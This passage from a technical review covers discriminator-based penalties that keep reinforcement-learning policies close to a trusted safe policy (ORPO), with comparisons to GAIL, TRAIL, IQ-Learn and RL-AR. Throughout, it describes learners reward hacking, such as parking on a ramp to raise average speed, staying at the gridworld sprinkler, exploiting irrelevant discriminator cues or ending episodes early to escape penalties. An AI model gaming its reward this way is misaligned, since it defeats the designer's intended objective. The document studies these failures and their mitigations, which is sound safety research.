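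Blondé and colleagues studied off-policy imitation, which reuses old experience to reduce interaction with the environment. It trains a value network to predict the current reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state. If the discriminator has memorised the expert's data, the reward has narrow peaks at those data points. The value network reproduces these peaks, and the policy overfits to them. Methods that sum rewards over a whole episode have less of this problem, because one peak has little influence on a long sum.

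The experiments fit this account. Without a gradient penalty, off-policy agents learned almost nothing. They did somewhat better with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can magnify its input, or label smoothing, which adds noise to the labels of expert data, but they still fell far short of the expert. With a gradient penalty, they came close to the expert. On-policy agents reached peak performance without a gradient penalty, and in two of five tasks they reached it faster than with one. Since ORPO uses PPO, which is nearly on-policy, the claim that a gradient penalty is necessary doesn't apply to it.

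The claim is too strong even for off-policy imitation. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties were only slightly worse, but so were dropout and weight decay, which are standard regularisers not designed for adversarial training. On the four easiest tasks, which Blondé and colleagues had also used, agents did very well without a regulariser.

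The difference probably comes from the other settings. According to Orsini and colleagues, the earlier study used a single configuration. In their own study, unregularised discriminators worked best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Training this slowly seems to act as a regulariser. Together, the two studies suggest that something must stop the discriminator from becoming too sharp, and that a gradient penalty is one of several ways to do it.

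On two manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, Orsini and colleagues found that regularisers helped more than they had with machine-generated demonstrations, and that smaller discriminators worked better. GAIL's reward, which minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also beat the logit, which had been best with the machine-generated data. They suspect that minimising a bounded divergence helps because the agent may be unable to match the human behaviour exactly. But GAIL's reward never falls below zero, so it doesn't suit a designer who wants the penalty to keep growing as the learner exploits the proxy. Training a network to copy the human data and using it as the safe policy would give the learner a target it can match.

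Later work hasn't settled on one remedy. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, still combines PPO with a gradient penalty and a replay buffer. In Ovinnikov and Buhmann's off-policy tests with GAIL, a gradient penalty clearly helped two of four simulated robots and slightly lowered the scores of the other two. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that research has focused too much on training the discriminator, and that the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward also affects stability.

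### Irrelevant cues

A discriminator minimises its loss by using any difference between the expert's and the agent's logs, including background, timing and sensor noise. Żołna and colleagues explain that this gets worse as the agent improves. Early in training, the agent behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator can tell them apart by behaviour alone. Later, behaviour separates them less well, so the discriminator has to rely on irrelevant differences.

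A discriminator can tell the agent from the expert by details that are irrelevant to the task. In one set of experiments, simulated robot arms learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. When two extra blocks lay on the table, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. GAIL did much better when the agent's episodes started from those same positions, which confirmed the memorisation. In another test, changing the colour of the expert's gripper was enough to make GAIL perform worse.

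TRAIL uses two sets of images that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the first ten frames of the expert's and the agent's episodes, before either has done much. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, training reverses its loss on them so that the discriminator unlearns the difference. Both TRAIL and the version of GAIL it was compared with also end episodes early when the agent seems to be succeeding, so that success remains typical of the expert's data.

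With one block, GAIL scored about 165 out of 200 and TRAIL about 155. With the extra blocks, GAIL fell to 30, while TRAIL scored 180. Spectral normalisation didn't solve the problem, since the discriminator has to recognise block positions to be useful. TRAIL also needed random image distortions, such as changes in brightness. Without them, it scored only about 10 with the extra blocks.

A discriminator that relies on an irrelevant cue can penalise harmless differences and also fail to discourage unsafe behaviour. Suppose the trusted drives date from summer and the learner trains in winter. A discriminator that relies on snow gives all the learner's pairs the same high logit. If episodes have equal length, this constant penalty doesn't change which policy is best, and standing on the ramp is no longer penalised more than cruising. If the learner can influence the cue, for example by choosing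 cleared roads, it will learn to avoid snow instead of driving safely. Ovinnikov and Buhmann compare this kind of failure to reward hacking.

ORPO largely avoids such cues because it logs both policies in the same simulator. A designer who has only recordings needs another safeguard, and an easy one is to keep some trusted recordings out of training and see how the discriminator classifies them. When Żołna and colleagues did this with 25 new demonstrations, GAIL's discriminator scored them below 0.5, as if the agent had produced them, while its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores. But TRAIL's rule could teach the discriminator to ignore an exploit that begins in the opening frames.

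Ovinnikov and Buhmann add a term that favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across data from different sources, such as different experts or earlier versions of the policy. This doesn't require anyone to identify the cues. In the off-policy GAIL tests, the term beat the gradient penalty on all four simulated robots. They also report a consistent benefit in the navigation task, but there GAIL with two discriminator updates did better without the term than with it at any of the four strengths they tried.

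*DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the discriminator can penalise a car for its neighbours' behaviour in traffic simulations where one learned policy drives many cars. If two neighbouring cars collide, the discriminator gives a low score to a third car that is driving well, because human data rarely contains nearby collisions. The number of relations between neighbours grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours. *DecompGAIL* therefore gives the discriminator only the relations between a car and the map, and between that car and each neighbour. Training became more stable and the traffic more realistic.

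Leaving out inputs can also hide harm, such as a collision between two cars caused by a third car braking. Guo and colleagues partly cover this case by adding a share of the neighbours' rewards to each car's own. They also argue that general regularisation makes the discriminator less expressive. This matters on a road because a few centimetres separate a near miss from a collision, so the logit should change abruptly between them.

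### Methods without the adversarial game

Some imitation methods avoid these problems by not training a policy against a separate discriminator. Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, build the discriminator out of two policies, the previous one and a new one. Its probability that the expert produced a trajectory is

D = (new policy's probability of the actions) / (new policy's probability + previous policy's probability)

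If the new policy gives a trajectory's actions a probability of 0.06 and the previous policy gives them 0.02, the discriminator's output D is 0.75. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both policies. The method, ASAF, runs the previous policy and trains D to separate that policy's trajectories from the expert's, adjusting only the new policy. The new policy then becomes the current one. In the best possible classifier, the new policy equals the expert's, so no reinforcement learning step is needed.

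On simple control tasks, ASAF reached the expert's performance and stayed there, while GAIL's performance occasionally dropped. ASAF worked poorly on whole trajectories when episodes were long or varied in length, so Barde and colleagues had to split the trajectories into short windows or single steps. The single-step version assumes that the expert and the learner visit the same states equally often, which is true only once the imitation has succeeded.

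Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single function Q that determines both a policy and a reward:

policy: probability of a proportional to e^Q(s, a)

reward: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected V at the next state), with V(s) = log of the sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions

Training raises the reward on the expert's state-action pairs and lowers V at the starting states. With a penalty on squared rewards, this minimises the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert. In theory, the objective has a single optimum instead of a balance between two networks. On Atari games, IQ-Learn scored 3 to 7 times higher than earlier methods with a third of the environment interaction. But training can still be difficult without the adversarial game. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) points out that the objective can be far from smooth, and that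 IQ-Learn therefore relies heavily on regularising both Q and the policy.

Both methods are limited as regularisers because their objectives don't include the proxy reward. They train the learner to reproduce the expert's behaviour, so it can't improve on a mediocre safe policy. A designer could add the reward recovered by IQ-Learn to the proxy and train a new learner on the sum, but the recovered reward would stay fixed during training and the learner could exploit its errors. The methods may be more useful earlier, when a designer has only recordings and needs to train the safe policy that ORPO requires.

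## How the penalty changes exploration

PPO learns only from what the current policy does, and the discriminator penalty is part of its reward. Penalising an action makes the policy take it less often, so the next round's log contains fewer examples of it. One round in the traffic task logs 40,000 state-action pairs, so a manoeuvre that makes up 10% of the log appears 4,000 times. If the penalty reduces its share to 0.001%, it appears less than once per round on average. PPO then has almost no chance of learning that the manoeuvre is useful, even if it is.

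The penalty can also draw the learner towards states that it visits less often than the safe policy does. The logit is negative in those states, so subtracting it increases the reward.

### Why the penalty is not reward shaping

Designers often add rewards to guide exploration, and there is a way to do so without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a potential Φ and adds this to the reward at every step:

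γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the discounted sum over an endless episode, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(first state) remains. The learner doesn't choose its first state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

Suppose state A has a potential of 1, state B has a potential of 2, and γ is 0.99. Going from A to B adds 0.98 to the reward, and going back subtracts 1.01. The discounted total for the round trip is −0.02, so moving back and forth gains nothing. A discriminator penalty doesn't cancel in this way. In the three-pair traffic example, a KL penalty adds 0.34λ for every step of cruising and subtracts 3.00λ for every step on the ramp.

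A designer worried about reward hacking wants the penalty to change which policy is best. When the reward is average speed, the best policy is to park on the ramp, and shaping would not change that. The penalty does, but this also means it can demote a policy the designer would have preferred.

### One visit and a habit

Suppose the safe policy spends 0.1% of its time on some manoeuvre. The table shows the learner's penalty for each visit with λ = 1 and a perfect discriminator.

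| Learner's share of time | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| KL penalty per visit | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| χ² penalty per visit, policies otherwise differ (χ² of 1 from elsewhere) | 0 | 8.7 | 30.1 |
| χ² penalty per visit, policies otherwise identical | undefined | 31.6 | 31.6 |

With KL, the penalty per visit is small when visits are rare and grows as they become more frequent. Ten times as many visits incur 20 times the total penalty, because the penalty per visit doubles. The learner can therefore try the manoeuvre occasionally and see what it earns, incurring the full penalty only if it keeps going back. The χ² penalty works similarly when the two policies already differ in other ways. If they are otherwise identical, ORPO's division by √χ² means that rare visits no longer get a lower penalty, and even a slight increase in visits incurs a penalty of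 31.6 per visit.

The exact ratio is infinite from the learner's first visit to a region the safe policy never enters. A trained discriminator penalises early visits less. One new pair in a log of 40,000 barely changes its loss, so a smooth network's output may hardly change until the learner has returned many times. In that case, the learner can try out both improvements and exploits before the penalty becomes large.

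### How a better route stays hidden

Suppose the learner chooses between two roads for each trip. Both are harmless, and the new road earns 0.5 more proxy reward. With a KL penalty, the learner's best share for each road is proportional to

(safe policy's share) × e^(proxy reward / λ)

For λ = 0.1, this gives:

| Safe policy's use of the new road | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's best use of the new road | 60% | 13% | 1.5% | 0% |

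The new road has the same advantage in every column. Only the safe policy's behaviour differs, and in the last column no λ above zero would help. With the χ² penalty, the best choice is all-or-nothing. If the safe policy uses the new road 0.1% of the time, the learner should switch to it completely when λ is below about 0.016, and otherwise should use it no more than the safe policy does.

The last column shows the drawback of the support condition, which Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty can't exempt a good road, because a harmful road with the same proxy reward and history would get the same share.

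### Recovering from mistakes

A learner makes mistakes that a competent safe policy doesn't. If the trusted drivers never skid, their log contains no examples of steering out of a skid. A learner that skids therefore enters states that aren't in the log, and the discriminator penalises every step of a good recovery just as it would a bad one.

Whether the agent still learns to recover from a skid depends on what else it can do. Suppose each unfamiliar step carries a penalty of 3, a recovery takes 20 steps, and γ is 0.99. The total discounted penalty is 55 for recovering and 300 for skidding forever, so recovering is better. But if the agent can hit a barrier after two steps and end the episode, the total is only 6. Crashing is then the better choice unless the proxy reward deducts at least 49 for the crash, or driving after the recovery brings enough reward to make up the difference.

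Pham and colleagues avoid this problem with their recovery-based labels. Braking late but in time counts as a positive example, even if no trusted driver would have braked so late.

### When the learner can end an episode

The barrier is one case of a more general bias. In many tasks an episode can end early, after which the learner receives zero reward. This gives the learner an incentive to end the episode if every step brings a deduction, and to prolong it if every step brings a bonus.

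Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show this for imitation learning with a task that has three states. The expert moves from the start to a midpoint and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner goes to the midpoint, returns to the start, and only then repeats the expert's two moves. GAIL's usual reward is −log D, where D is the probability that a pair came from the learner. After training on both paths, the discriminator gives these rewards:

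| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of learner's moves | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Midpoint to goal | 50% | 25% | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Midpoint back to start | 0% | 25% | 1 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the direct path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more even though the discriminator identifies the backward move perfectly and gives it the lowest possible reward. That reward is zero, not negative, and the learner collects the reward for the opening move twice.

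The opposite reward, log(1 − D), is never positive. It suits tasks where speed matters, but the learner may end episodes quickly in tasks where it should survive as long as possible. The logit is also biased, even though it can have either sign. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the untrained learner and gives it almost entirely negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners commonly respond by ending episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

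The sign of the reward alone can have a large effect. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every pair, so each step earned 0.69 whatever the robot did. Without using any demonstrations, the policy scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. Experiments on tasks like this should include a constant reward as a control, to test whether an improvement comes from the discriminator.

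Their remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a separate state, marked by an extra input, in which the agent remains forever. The discriminator scores this state too. If experts rarely reach it as early as the learner does, the discriminator can detect the difference, and the learner receives a low reward for reaching it.

The experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. With −log D and no special treatment of episode endings, the arm failed completely to learn from 600 human demonstrations. The full method learned quickly, but its pseudocode also replaces −log D with the logit, so the comparison may combine two changes.

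### ORPO's missing "−1"

ORPO's pseudocode includes a −1 that the formula in the main text omits, and the same bias explains why this omission can matter. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory assumes that episodes never end, in which case the extra constant of λ/√χ² per step makes no difference.

If episodes can end, the constant penalises the learner for continuing. Suppose λ is 0.1, every step gives a proxy reward of 0.3, and the learner is close to the safe policy, with a χ² of 0.04. At a state-action pair that both policies visit equally often, e^d is 1. The pseudocode deducts nothing there, so the step is worth 0.3. The formula in the main text deducts 0.1/√0.04 = 0.5, so the step is worth −0.2 and the learner does better by ending the episode.

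The per-step penalty grows as the learner approaches the safe policy, because √χ² is in the denominator. At a χ² of 0.0004, the penalty is 5 per step. If a designer implemented the formula from the main text in a task where episodes can end early, it would therefore penalise the learner most for continuing an episode when it was behaving almost exactly as intended.

Including the −1 removes only part of the incentive to end episodes early. Averaged over the learner's own pairs, the deduction is still λ·√χ² per step, or λ times the divergence with KL, so a learner that has left the safe policy for good reasons is still penalised for each further step. Treating the end as a state would help here too. If the safe policy's episodes last 100 steps and the learner's last 50, then with γ = 0.99 the safe policy spends 37% of its discounted time in the ended state and the learner spends 60%. The logit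 there is 0.50, so the learner is also penalised for ending early.

### Runs in which the penalty made things worse

In some settings in Laidlaw and colleagues' full results, the learner did worse with a penalty than without one. They do not explain these runs, so the explanations below are inferences.

In the tomato gridworld, the learner reached a median true reward of 2.35 without a penalty. The two weakest χ² penalties on state-action pairs lowered this to 0.53 and 0.60, while the next one up raised it to 9.04. KL penalties had a similar effect over a wider range:

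| KL coefficient λ | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | 2.31 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 7.32 |
| Actions only | 2.52 | 2.98 | 4.59 | 6.10 | 6.33 | 6.26 | 6.26 |

Chance is an unlikely cause, since most of these medians have standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 across the five seeds. A penalty this weak evidently doesn't keep the learner away from the sprinkler, and may even have helped the learner exploit it. The sprinkler is at the end of a narrow hallway, and the gridworld is the only one of the four simulators in which the learner doesn't start as a copy of the safe policy. The bonuses for underused pairs could have made an untrained learner explore more widely, find the sprinkler sooner and stay there longer. Action penalties have no bonus for visiting neglected states, and their results show no dip.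 Comparing the time spent at the sprinkler with and without the penalty would test this explanation.

Because of the dip, starting with a small penalty isn't necessarily cautious. A designer who tried λ = 0.0016 and then 0.016 would have seen the result get worse and might have given up before reaching 0.08.

In the glucose simulator, the harm came from strong penalties. The safe policy scores −72.6 (in thousands), and the learner starts as a copy of it. An overwhelming penalty should simply hold the learner there, much as strong penalties did in the traffic task. Instead, the strongest χ² penalty on state-action pairs gave −113.3, although half that strength gave −50.9. KL followed the same pattern:

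| KL coefficient λ | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | −48.9 | −49.6 | −78.3 | −106.6 | −127.3 | −118.5 |
| States only | −82.9 | −58.4 | −59.0 | −75.9 | −98.1 | −112.5 |
| Actions only | −84.1 | −98.3 | −88.6 | −82.1 | −73.4 | −88.6 |

Errors in the discriminator could cause this. When the learner is nearly identical to the safe policy, the correct logits are close to 0, so most of the discriminator's output is error. With λ = 0.6, an error of 0.1 in a logit changes the reward by 0.06, more than the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.05, so PPO would be training largely on noise.

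The χ² penalty has this problem even with an accurate discriminator. If the logits are wrong by about 0.1 in either direction, the values of e^d − 1 are also about 0.1 in size, and they average about 0.005. Dividing 0.1 by the square root of that average, 0.07, gives a deduction of about 1.4λ. If the errors shrink to 0.01, the estimate of √χ² also shrinks tenfold, so the deduction stays at about 1.4λ. At the strongest setting, this is again more than the proxy's standard deviation.

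This can't be the whole explanation, because the action penalties need no discriminator and the strongest KL version still finished at −88.6. Training may also have disturbed the policy in other ways, such as through an inaccurate value network at the start. A designer can measure the discriminator's contribution in advance by training it on two separate logs from the safe policy. The correct logit is then always 0, so any other output on fresh samples is error. The typical size of that error, multiplied by λ, should be well below the normal variation of the proxy reward.

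In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states also did worse than no penalty at λ = 0.006, giving −58.1 compared with −29.6. Doubling the penalty's strength gave −10.6. The standard deviation at λ = 0.006 is 47, so a few very bad seeds may account for the poor result.

### Where trusted data helps exploration

When reward is rare, trusted data can show the learner where to look. Suppose a reward is at the end of a corridor with 20 junctions, each with two exits, one of which is a dead end. A learner that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in a million attempts, so PPO has almost nothing to learn from.

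If the safe policy already takes the route to the reward, the penalty guides the learner along it. The random learner reaches the place after the first junction half as often as the safe policy does, the next place a quarter as often, and so on. The discriminator's logits at these places are −0.69, −1.39 and so on, so a KL penalty gives a bonus that grows by 0.69λ with each correct turn. PPO can learn from these bonuses long before the learner first reaches the reward. Kang and colleagues' method uses demonstrations in much the same way.

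The χ² penalty helps exploration less than KL does, because e^d − 1 never falls below −1. In units of λ/√χ², its bonus is 0.50 after the first junction, 0.75 after the second and nearly 1 everywhere further on, so it soon almost stops growing. Protection against exploits is a reason to prefer χ², but KL is better at guiding exploration towards distant trusted behaviour.

### The penalty comes after the visit

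A penalty doesn't make training itself safe, because ORPO penalises a dangerous manoeuvre only after the learner has carried it out, possibly thousands of times in one round. That is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. Starting from a copy of the safe policy reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because PPO has to try new behaviour to improve.

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, provide evidence that a deduction from the reward does little to protect early training. Their tasks deduct 10,000 or 100,000 when the system leaves a permitted range. The table shows how many of the first 100 training episodes ended because the system left its safe range, averaged over five runs.

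| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Pole balanced on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ordinary reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| Learned correction added to a controller | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SAC started from scratch here, which makes its figures worse than those of a learner that starts with a safe policy. Training first in an approximate model of each system reduced its failures, but it still failed in every task.

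RL-AR is Tian and colleagues' own method. It intervenes before the action instead of charging for it afterwards. A conventional controller uses the approximate model to look 20 steps ahead (100 in the simpler glucose task), finds the best sequence of actions that stays within the safety limits, and proposes the first of them. An SAC learner proposes another action. A small network called the focus module looks at the state and outputs a weight β between 0 and 1, and the system carries out the mixture

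β · (controller's action) + (1 − β) · (learner's action)

The controller's weight, β, starts at 0.999 or more in every state, so the controller determines almost all of the mixed action at first. Tian and colleagues show that the average mixed action is the one the learner would choose under a penalty for departing from the controller's action, with a coefficient of β/(1 − β). This coefficient is at least 999 at the start and equals 1 when β is one half. Training then adjusts β in each state to produce the mixture with the highest return predicted by the value network.

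Because the weight β depends on the state, the learner can take over in states where it has experience while the controller stays in charge elsewhere. In the simpler glucose task, returns rose more steadily with a state-dependent weight than with a single weight for all states. After training, RL-AR matched SAC's return on the pole task and exceeded it on the other three.

The protection depends on how accurate the controller's model is. When Tian and colleagues varied the simulated patient, failures appeared only when two of the patient's parameters were both at or below three-eighths of the values in the model. The misleading model caused all of these failures, and the focus module then quickly handed control to the learner. Mixing actions also carries a risk in some tasks. If the controller steers left around an obstacle and the learner steers right, the average of their actions leads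 straight into it.

RL-AR doesn't solve reward hacking, and Tian and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their rewards, including the deductions for failure, measure what they want. With a flawed proxy, the value network would correctly predict that parking on the ramp gives a higher average speed, and the focus module would reduce β in just those states. In their theory, β falls to 0 once the learner has found the best policy for its reward. To prevent reward hacking, a state-dependent weight would have to depend on how far the designer trusts the proxy in each state, which can't be inferred from the learner's returns.

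### Relaxing the penalty over time

A single penalty coefficient has to prevent harm and still allow exploration. Pham and colleagues write that low collision penalties can lead to reckless movement, while high ones can discourage exploration. One response is to penalise departures from trusted behaviour heavily at first, then reduce the penalty as the learner improves.

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues train a policy they call the guide in a laboratory or simulator, where accidents are acceptable, before anyone knows what the real task will be. The guide receives no task reward. Its reward increases with the distance it moves at each step, which encourages it to explore, and it must keep its expected safety cost below a limit.

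When training on the real task begins, a KL term pulls the actions of a new policy, the student, towards the guide's. The pull depends on how safe the student is, and it fades as training progresses. The guide also collects the early experience. In one version its share of the control falls steadily, and in another it takes over whenever behaviour becomes unsafe. Yang and colleagues report that the student solved the real task faster than a policy trained from scratch or an adapted pretrained one, without violating the safety constraint. That constraint limits the expected cost of an episode, so it permits a few unsafe actions. The method also requires the laboratory to reproduce everything about the real environment that affects safety.

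Removing the guide's influence makes sense in their setting, because the task reward is correct and the safety cost still applies. When a discriminator penalty is used to prevent reward hacking, the task reward is flawed and there is no separate safety cost. Once λ falls far enough, the policy again gains more from the exploit than it loses to the penalty, as it did in the traffic task at 0.05σ. A designer could stop the decay at some minimum, but choosing that minimum is as hard as choosing λ.

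### Wider safe data and exploration bonuses

It may be better to widen what counts as trusted. In the two-road example, increasing the safe policy's use of the new road from 0.1% to 1% raises the learner's best share on that road from 13% to 60%, with no change in λ. Adding recordings of drivers recovering from skids on a test track would make recovery count as trusted too. The random actions in the tomato gridworld's safe policy may be one reason the penalty worked so well there at suitable strengths.

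Random actions are a crude way to widen the data, because they add harmful behaviour along with the harmless. If the wider policy stands on the ramp 5% of the time instead of 1%, the logit for a learner that stands there 20% of the time falls from 3.00 to 1.39. The guarantee also changes to one of improvement over the wider policy, which may be worse than the original. A policy like Yang and colleagues' guide is a better source of data, since it explores under a safety limit, but someone must be able to specify the safety cost.

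Another option is to keep the penalty and add a separate bonus for exploring. A bonus for novelty opposes a penalty for unfamiliarity, but the two can work together if the bonus fades. Suppose the penalty for an unfamiliar place is 3 per visit and the bonus is 5 divided by the square root of the number of visits so far, counting the current one. The learner gains 2.0 on its first visit and 0.5 on its second, then loses 0.1 on its third and more on each later visit. This encourages it to try the place briefly and then stay away, but even a brief trial is too risky somewhere like the edge of a cliff.

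A bonus for randomness is milder, because it rewards varied actions wherever the learner is. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that RL-AR's mixing reduces exploration and rely on SAC's randomness bonus to compensate. In the simpler glucose task, RL-AR learned faster and reached a higher return with SAC than with TD3, a similar algorithm without the bonus. ORPO's experiments also included a small randomness bonus in all four simulators, so the adverse runs occurred despite it.

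Neither kind of bonus distinguishes a useful discovery from an exploit. A designer can separate finding new behaviour from judging it by running a novelty-seeking policy in a simulator and having people review what it finds. The designer can then add the behaviour they approve to the trusted data, so the learner can use it without being penalised for its unfamiliarity.
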